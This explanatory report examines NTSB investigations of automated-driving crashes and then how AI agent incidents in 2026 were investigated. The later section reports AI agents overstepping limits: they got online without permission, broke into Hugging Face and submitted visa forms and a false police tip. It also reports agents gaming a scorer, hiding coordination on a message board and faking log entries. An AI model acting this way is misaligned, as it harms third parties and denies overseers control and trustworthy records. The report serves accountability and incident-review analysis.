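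It is harder to establish how domestic surges affect the agency's other work. In 2006, GAO found that the NTSB had no full cost accounting system to show managers what each investigation cost. In 2023, GAO found that the agency still couldn't use its data on staff time to decide where to put people, despite years of effort. According to its 2024 annual report, the NTSB has since given supervisors dashboards with current data on staffing and labour costs. For most of the past two decades, though, managers had no reliable way to work out how much other work a launch would delay.

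### How long investigations take

The average NTSB investigation took 18.7 months in 2016 and 21.6 months in 2020, according to figures the agency gave GAO. Congress raised concerns about slow reports when it considered the NTSB's reauthorisation in 2023.

The agency seems to have improved since then. For fiscal 2025, the NTSB reported that it beat its target for the average age of open investigations and met its target for the number more than two years old. These ratings, "exceeded" and "met", don't show how long a case takes.

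Flying reported nearly 1,250 active investigations at about the time the NTSB was seeking its 2026 budget, and the agency issued 1,436 investigation reports in 2025. If those figures are typical, the average case stays open for roughly 10 or 11 months. That is about half the 2020 average, though the two may not count the same set of cases. Small aviation accidents dominate the average, and the best-known recent investigations took longer, between 12 and 20 months.

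The backlog may have shrunk slightly in 2025, because the NTSB issued more reports than the 1,300 or so new domestic cases it takes on in a year. Several changes could have helped:

- **Simpler investigations.** The agency handles most of its Class 4 aviation cases remotely.
- **Common management.** In 2020, it put the four transport offices under one deputy managing director, who could standardise how they work.
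- **Better tracking.** A case management system introduced in fiscal 2019 lets managers follow the progress of each investigation.
- **New equipment.** The NTSB tripled its drone fleet in fiscal 2025, so investigators can record a large or dangerous site more quickly.

The effect of these changes is hard to separate from that of the staff the NTSB added in 2023 and 2024. If most of the difference came from the new staff, the recent departures could reverse it.

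GAO's 2023 report also questioned whether the NTSB has the right mix of people. The agency had surveyed its staff about training, but it had no full list of the skills it needed or the skills its employees had. GAO recommended that it properly assess the gaps. Such gaps matter more at a small agency, where a single retirement can remove most of the knowledge of a subject. The NTSB took no position on GAO's recommendations but described steps it would take in response.

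### The accidents nobody investigated

From fiscal 2017 to 2021, the NTSB reported 8,958 accidents that it was legally required to investigate but did not. That is more than the number of investigations it carried out. About 99% were in its railroad category, which included the deaths of trespassers on the tracks. Officials told GAO that the agency lacked the resources to investigate some of these accidents and expected little safety benefit from investigating others.

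Congress dealt with most of this in May 2024 by removing the duty to investigate many crossing and trespasser deaths. The NTSB welcomed the change, which lets it concentrate on the crossing and trespasser accidents where investigations offer the greatest safety benefits. This is a sensible use of a few dozen railroad specialists. But the number of required investigations the agency misses should now fall sharply even if it completes no more of them than before, so a lower number in future reports won't be evidence that the railroad office has caught up.

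Congress kept the duty to investigate every civil aviation accident, which GAO had criticised in 2006, so the aviation office got no similar relief.

### The emergency fund

The NTSB has a separate emergency fund for extraordinary costs. It held $2 million in 2000 and $1,997,884 in 2025. The agency has drawn on it for only one accident in that time, the crash of American Airlines flight 587 in Belle Harbor, New York, in November 2001.

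The NTSB first committed $491,687 from the fund to that case, and later adjustments reduced that to $358,601. In 2004, Congress restored that amount, then took away $2,116 under the same law. The balance has not changed since.

The agency didn't use the fund for the Washington collision and asked for no new money for it in 2027. The full balance would cover about five days of the agency's ordinary spending, and inflation has cut what the fund can buy by almost half since 2000. The fund could still pay for an unexpected salvage contract or an expensive test.

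Reserve money can't supply a trained investigator the week after an accident, which may be partly why the fund has gone untouched. Help from other agencies, such as the Navy's salvage work in the Potomac, seems to matter more.

### The shutdown and the shrinking Board

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress failed to agree on funding. Federal law bars agencies from employing people without funding except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. An agency can respond to a new accident under that exception, but it has a weaker case for routine work on an old one.

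On 4 November, a UPS MD-11 cargo jet crashed on take-off in Louisville, Kentucky. The NTSB had to begin a major investigation five weeks into the shutdown, while it was trying to finish the report on the Washington collision. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the shutdown affected smaller cases. InvestigateTV reported that the agency's investigators visited fewer accident scenes during earlier shutdowns.

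The Board itself has also lost members. The White House removed Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026, according to AVweb's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*. Inman was the NTSB's spokesperson after the Washington collision and left less than two months after the Board finished that case. John DeLeeuw, a former airline safety executive and Boeing 787 captain, joined in March 2026, which brought the Board back to four members.

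In August, vice chairman Michael Graham announced that he would retire on 2 October 2026. NTSB (2026) gave no reason. The Senate had confirmed him for another term three months earlier. Unless a new member arrived first, his departure would leave Homendy, DeLeeuw and Thomas Chapman on the board. Chapman's term expired at the end of 2023 and DeLeeuw's expires at the end of 2026, but the law lets members stay until a successor takes over.

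The Board needs at least three members to carry out its duties. If it had exactly three, a single resignation or removal would stop it from adopting reports. Staff issue nearly all the NTSB's reports under authority delegated by the Board, and they might be able to continue, although the legal position would be less certain. Reports on the largest accidents, which the Board votes on itself, would certainly have to wait.

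Board vacancies affect the go teams too. With only three members to travel as spokespeople, each has to be on call for a third of the year. If two major accidents happened in the same week, one member might be left in Washington to handle everything else. An investigator-in-charge can lead an investigation without a Board member at the scene, but would then have to spend more time with reporters and less with the evidence.

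## How has the NTSB investigated failures of automated driving?

The NTSB's highway office can choose its cases, and since 2016 it has repeatedly chosen crashes in which software was driving. Between May 2016 and March 2019, it investigated four crashes of cars in partial automation mode, three of them fatal, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). It also investigated a minor shuttle collision in Las Vegas and the first fatal crash of a test vehicle under automated control.

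A car with **partial automation** (Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5) steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving within a limited area and doesn't need a driver to take over. After a Level 2 crash, investigators study the driver as closely as the software, but a robotaxi may have nobody inside.

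### What the regulator does

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles and can act when it finds a safety defect. The states regulate how people operate vehicles on public roads. NHTSA's defects office looks at a whole product, such as every car that runs a particular version of a company's driving software. Companies notify NHTSA of their recalls, and under a standing order manufacturers must also report certain crashes that involve automation.

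The NTSB has none of these powers. It investigates particular events, and its findings can include NHTSA's own shortcomings. By the time of the Uber crash described below, NHTSA had published two nonbinding policies on automated vehicles. Developers could choose to submit assessments of their own safety, but NHTSA did not approve or reject them. The NTSB later called this process inadequate.

### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

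At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with experimental driving software, which was in control at the time. The only person in the vehicle was the operator, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB learned of the crash the next day and sent specialists in highway and vehicle factors, motor carrier operations, human performance and onboard recorders, according to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Staff from its research and engineering office joined them. The highway office rarely investigates a single death on a city street, but this crash involved an emerging technology, one of the office's stated reasons for taking a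 case.

The parties were Uber's group, two Volvo companies and Arizona's Department of Transportation. The working group on the software had only three members, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* in the public file. Ensar Becic of the NTSB chaired it, and the other two came from Uber and Volvo.

Uber gave the investigators a dataset that covered the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. Becic's group turned this into a timeline:

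| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
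| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the SUV's path | Along the SUV's lane |

The software tracked the pedestrian from first detection until impact, but it discarded her earlier positions every time it changed her classification. Without that history, it predicted her path from the new label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and treated an unknown object as stationary, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

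At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, during which the SUV would not brake and the operator would get no warning.

After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel just before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

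Uber's software switched off the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking system, partly because that system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly.

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that Uber's staff used to log problems. But records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip and that she had not touched the tablet in the last 19 minutes. Video from a camera facing her showed that, for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

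NTSB investigators also went to the scene at the same time of night as the crash and found that people could see much better than the video from the SUV's forward camera indicated. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that even an attentive driver would have had little chance of avoiding her. But in a police test four days after the crash, an officer in the SUV could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

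The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It did not give the misclassification as the cause, reasoning that an experimental system can be expected to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. Uber had made the operator the main safeguard but did little to make sure she was paying attention.

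The NTSB named Uber's poor safety culture as the source of three contributing factors: weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against operators becoming complacent because the automation usually worked. Uber had no safety division, and it had replaced two-person crews with single operators some months before the crash. It rarely checked its videos of operators, even though the checks it made had caught 18 people breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian, who had taken drugs and was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

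The order of these causes is debatable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times, and Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that people are "notoriously poor monitors". If he is right, a design that depends on one person watching for hours seems at least as important a cause as that person's lapse. But the order had little effect on the NTSB's recommendations. All six went to organisations: two each to NHTSA and Arizona, and one each to the association of state motor vehicle agencies and Uber.

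### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X veered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and struck a concrete barrier at more than 70 mph. The driver, an Apple engineer named Walter Huang, died. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, attributed the death to a combination of failures, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. One was that the crash cushion in front of the barrier was already damaged, and Huang would probably have survived if it had been intact.

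By 27 March, two investigators were working on the case. According to Fortune (2018), the NTSB said it was unclear whether Tesla's automated control system, Autopilot, had been active. The agency said it was also examining the fire after the crash and how to make the car safe to move.

To find out what a Tesla's software was doing, investigators depend heavily on Tesla. The clearest account is of another fatal crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla connected to the wrecked car through its private network, then gave the NTSB a 26-page report from the event data recorder, the car's log data, and video. The speed of the truck that the Tesla hit also came from the Tesla's camera.

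In the Mountain View investigation, Tesla signed the NTSB's party agreement and then publicly released crash data. Sumwalt told Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the NTSB typically removes parties that do this, and Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay. Around 10 April, Tesla issued another press statement without consulting the agency. The NTSB (2018) removed it as a party two days later.

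Tesla says it left the investigation. On 11 April it said that "an agreement that prevents public release of information for over a year is unacceptable," and it later accused the NTSB of itself releasing incomplete information to the press, according to Fortune. The NTSB's letter supports the agency's account of the broken agreement, whichever side ended the relationship. Tesla's complaint about the wait has some merit, since the final report took 23 months, and for most of that time other Tesla owners were driving cars with similar software.

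Even after its removal, Tesla remained a party to two other NTSB investigations of its cars, and the NTSB still expected it to answer requests for data. The investigation it was removed from took only three months longer than the one in Tempe, where the companies stayed to the end. Losing Tesla's engineers doesn't seem to have slowed the NTSB much, perhaps because it still had a legal right to the evidence. The NTSB sanctioned Boeing more mildly in 2024, letting it remain a party.

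The Board found Autopilot partly to blame. The car did not slow down or alert Huang before it hit the barrier, and a game was running on his phone. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) reported that the Board warned of insufficient federal oversight of partial automation and issued nine recommendations. One asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable safety risk.

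### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into a stopped Honda on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars on an interstate in Philadelphia at 72 mph, killing both of their drivers. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

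The NTSB covered both crashes in one report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Each crash had its own lead investigator, but according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Involving Ford's Hands-Free BlueCruise Partial Automation System* (2026), the staff list for the Board meeting names only one vehicle automation investigator, Ensar Becic, who had chaired the software group in Tempe. His work on both Tempe and these crashes gave the NTSB continuity, but it also suggests that few of its staff do this work.

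Ford and the San Antonio police were parties to the NTSB's Texas investigation. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged the Ford's driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the charge was still pending when the NTSB finished its work, Newsday reported.

**Why the cars didn't stop.** Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the software might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in traffic. Uber had given a similar reason for its one-second pause. The cars also had a separate emergency braking system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed at night. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit.

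**Why the drivers didn't stop.** BlueCruise uses a camera to monitor the driver's eyes and gives an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. The NTSB tested the system with its own driver and found two weaknesses. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The system also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

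The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by her phone, and travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB also blamed Ford for a design that allowed such speeds while BlueCruise was on.

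Investigators had less data than they wanted. Neither car recorded which speed limit the software had detected, or whether the feature that adjusts speed to the limit was on. Some of the data the San Antonio car sent to Ford ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. Ford's data programs also didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so the company could be slow to learn of one.

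NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation of BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto. In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record how these systems are working and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA began investigating the Waymo problem before the NTSB did. It opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025 after a news report that a Waymo robotaxi had driven past a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The agency then estimated that about 2,000 vehicles used the software, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*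 (2026).

The problem continued after the recall. The NTSB opened its investigation in late January 2026, when the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about two dozen cases, none involving a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying the company was confident that it was safer around school buses than human drivers.

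The NTSB opened this investigation because of a pattern of behaviour in a fleet, and it had no wreckage to examine. According to School Bus Fleet, the NTSB told reporters that investigators would travel to Austin to gather information on the whole series of incidents. The parties to the investigation are Waymo and the Austin Independent School District. The preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), doesn't list the investigators or their specialties.

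It describes an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a month after the recall. A school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin, turned on its red lights and extended its stop arms. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop. Its software then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

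Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This gives some support to Peña's comparison with human drivers, though it doesn't excuse Waymo. The more important finding is that the software stopped correctly, then drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. A software update might not fix that mistake, which has more to do with how Waymo trains its remote staff and what they can see. The NTSB hasn't said how many of the other incidents involved remote staff.

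The Austin radio station Talk1370 reported that the agency later added a 25 March incident to the case. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

The NTSB opened a second Waymo investigation after a robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January. The child reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. NHTSA opened its own evaluation on 28 January after Waymo reported the crash to it.

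### How the cases compare

| | Tempe | Mountain View | BlueCruise | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One death, in a test vehicle | One death, with automation possibly on | Two crashes eight days apart, three deaths | About two dozen traffic violations, no collisions |
| Team | Five highway specialties and laboratory staff | Two investigators in the field at first | A lead investigator for each crash and one automation specialist | Investigators sent to Austin |
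| Main data | Uber's logs and playback, partly checked against Volvo's | Tesla expected to supply data after losing party status | Ford's recorders and the data its cars transmitted, with gaps | Video evidence, with Waymo as a party |
| Time to final report | 20 months | 23 months | 25 months from the first crash | Still open at the preliminary report |

NTSB reports on automated driving take about two years, and companies change their software much faster. Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash. It resumed testing that December, 11 months before the NTSB's report, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with two people in each vehicle and a top speed of 25 mph. Uber had removed the one-second pause, taught the software that pedestrians may cross away from crosswalks, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. NTSB investigators had raised safety problems with Uber during the investigation,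 so their work may have influenced these changes before the NTSB made any recommendations.

Regulators have moved more slowly. By the time the Tempe report came out, Arizona hadn't changed its rules for tests with an operator on board. According to *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB responded to a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, by recommending in 2017 that manufacturers prevent drivers from using partial automation where it wasn't designed to work and find a better way to check that drivers are paying attention. BlueCruise partly meets both recommendations with its mapped highways and eye camera. But in 2026 the United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring and no requirement to record what partial automation was doing, so the NTSB again asked NHTSA for both. NHTSA has recently issued a standard for emergency braking that covers situations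 like the two Ford crashes.

### What investigators could and couldn't explain

In Tempe, the NTSB established when the software detected the woman, how it labelled her, where it expected her to go, and why it didn't brake. It could do this because Uber was testing the software and kept detailed logs, and because many of the failures came from rules that Uber's engineers had written and could explain. In the Ford cases, nobody can recover even the speed limit the software had detected, because the cars never stored it.

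The investigators also relied on companies for some of the evidence about what would have happened under different conditions. Uber ran a simulation showing that its newer software would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The NTSB attributed this result to Uber and did not indicate that it had repeated the test.

The hardest question was why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB's explanation is that Uber hadn't designed it to consider jaywalkers. That better explains why the software failed to predict her path than why it mislabeled her, because the NTSB also found that it could classify someone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. If the classifier had learned from examples, as these systems usually do, answering this question would probably have required its training data or tests on similar scenes. The 16-page report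 by Becic's group includes neither.

This gap mattered little in Tempe, because Uber could stop its software from discarding tracking history without knowing the reason for each label, and the NTSB's recommendations dealt with the safeguards around the software. A robotaxi with no operator has fewer safeguards, so an unexplained mistake is more serious. The NTSB has not yet explained why, on a clear morning in Austin, Waymo's software needed help to tell whether a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms had its signals on.

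## Who investigates when an AI agent fails today, and how quickly?

Outside transport, no US agency investigates AI agent failures the way the NTSB investigates aircraft accidents, so the developer largely decides what anyone else can see. In the largest case of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. In the smaller cases, the public has mostly had to rely on the developer's own account.

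All the cases below involved agents that a developer was training or testing. None involved an agent that a customer had put to work.

### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve data that proved it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them got online and began to communicate with each other, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

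Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed several smaller cases on 9 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them because they were incomplete.

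Anthropic also described a test in which a model couldn't use the practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one online and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats this as the explanation for the visa forms. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't name the agency in its example, as PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out.

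In the other October case, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it.

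Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions," according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Visa forms | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July 2026 | One form in May 2026, and 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 (accounts differ) | 18 July 2026 |
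| When the developer noticed | 19 July, with earlier signs from late May | Late September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| When it told those affected | 20 July | 8 October | 7 October |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 October | 9 October |
| Who investigated | OpenAI with the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic | Anthropic, while the police checked their own systems |
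| What outsiders could see | The three researchers saw about 1,300 agent records, and the public got two long reports | A summary that named no agencies | The model's message and a description of its instructions |

Two other sets of cases came out earlier. Anthropic reported in July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. The company had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. OpenAI's models also got into government websites in Australia and the United States, according to the Polish TVN24 report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The Australian case, in June, involved a Medicare portal.

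### Why the delays were so long

In each case in the table, noticing the problem took longer than telling the people affected. OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to call the police.

The visa forms went unnoticed even longer, at least four months for the one submitted in May. A State Department official dated the other 19 to August 2025, according to PJ Media, which would mean Anthropic missed them for more than a year. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026, which would make the delay a month or two.

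An aircraft accident is usually obvious, but a clerk who receives an incomplete visa form can't tell from the form that an AI agent sent it. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing old test records. It began in July with its cybersecurity tests, where internet access should have been off, then widened the search to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet. How quickly it found the cases therefore depended on when it decided to look and how widely it searched.

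Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that delay was in detection, but the nine days after 28 September are harder to excuse, since Anthropic could have worked out whom to call from the web address alone.

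Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun to reconstruct it, before it spoke with OpenAI's team, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face had also told the public that an AI agent was responsible, without knowing whose agent it was. A smaller victim with no security team might have learned of the attack only from the developer, if at all.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

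OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble nearly seven weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give these dates:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. Others find such notes and start to use the service as a message board.
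- **Late May:** An internal team observes an agent using the message board and getting online without permission.
- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the service.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity crashes the service. OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the service offline and preserves its storage.
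- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and get online again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. By then, agents have also gained administrator access to part of its own research systems.

The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI. They closed the route the agents had used and removed exposed credentials, which would have been a reasonable response to a break-in by an outsider. But this did little to stop a model that had learned in training to look for such routes, and the agents found another within a day of the restart.

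OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The company deserves credit for publishing the 27 June decision, which outsiders could not have learned of otherwise.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

The closest thing to an independent investigation in any of these cases is a joint review by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the review's findings and methods.

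Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, and started that evening. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. After the researchers raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August. The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

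**Money.** METR took no payment. OpenAI gave the researchers free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked to include the last one.

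The researchers worked mainly from transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection left out many agents that used the message board for other purposes, so the sample is a poor guide to how widespread the behaviour was.

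On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set, and the total came to about 1,300. The researchers also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for whatever they wanted. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, but it stopped the investigators from putting the model back in the same situation to see what it would do.

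The researchers at first thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, which turned out to be the main organiser. If the review had ended after the planned two days, they would probably have described the incident differently.

### What they concluded

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly. The agents' instructions allowed only one method of attack. In the transcripts, some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

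The review contradicts part of OpenAI's first explanation. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents could already work out the answers but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that reasoning about the scorer had led many agents to continue.

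The test did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board.

Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries. All the faked entries the researchers found were obvious trial runs. The researchers saw no sign that any agent had erased its history, but they couldn't rule it out.

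This finding suggests that future investigators may have to check whether agents tampered with the evidence, whereas the main risk to a flight recorder is damage in the crash. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough access to OpenAI's systems to feasibly delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in a way that matters.

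### How far to trust the review

To test how complete their evidence was, the researchers picked 100 random messages and traced each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is a strong result for six days' work, and much better evidence than OpenAI's assurance alone would have been.

The analysis is less reliable. Many transcripts are millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of notes. These agents made mistakes that took a while to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

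The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

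OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the review. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the researchers' private version had more than 100. The two sides looked for wording to mark each removal, and the report opens with a statement that, apart from what it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the researchers on this, though the researchers had good reason to object publicly if it weren't true.

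METR also faced a subtler pressure because it needs companies to keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is unusually frank, and any investigator who works by invitation will have the same problem.

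The review's largest limit is that the agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The review also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The only published explanation comes from OpenAI, which says that training had rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents trained to work in teams had probably carried the habit over to tasks where they should have worked alone.

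These admissions are specific and may well be right, but they are the part of the investigation that corresponds to a probable cause, and no outsider has checked them. METR itself had argued in July for independent inquiries into root causes as well as behaviour. It said a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower first look could give the public basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

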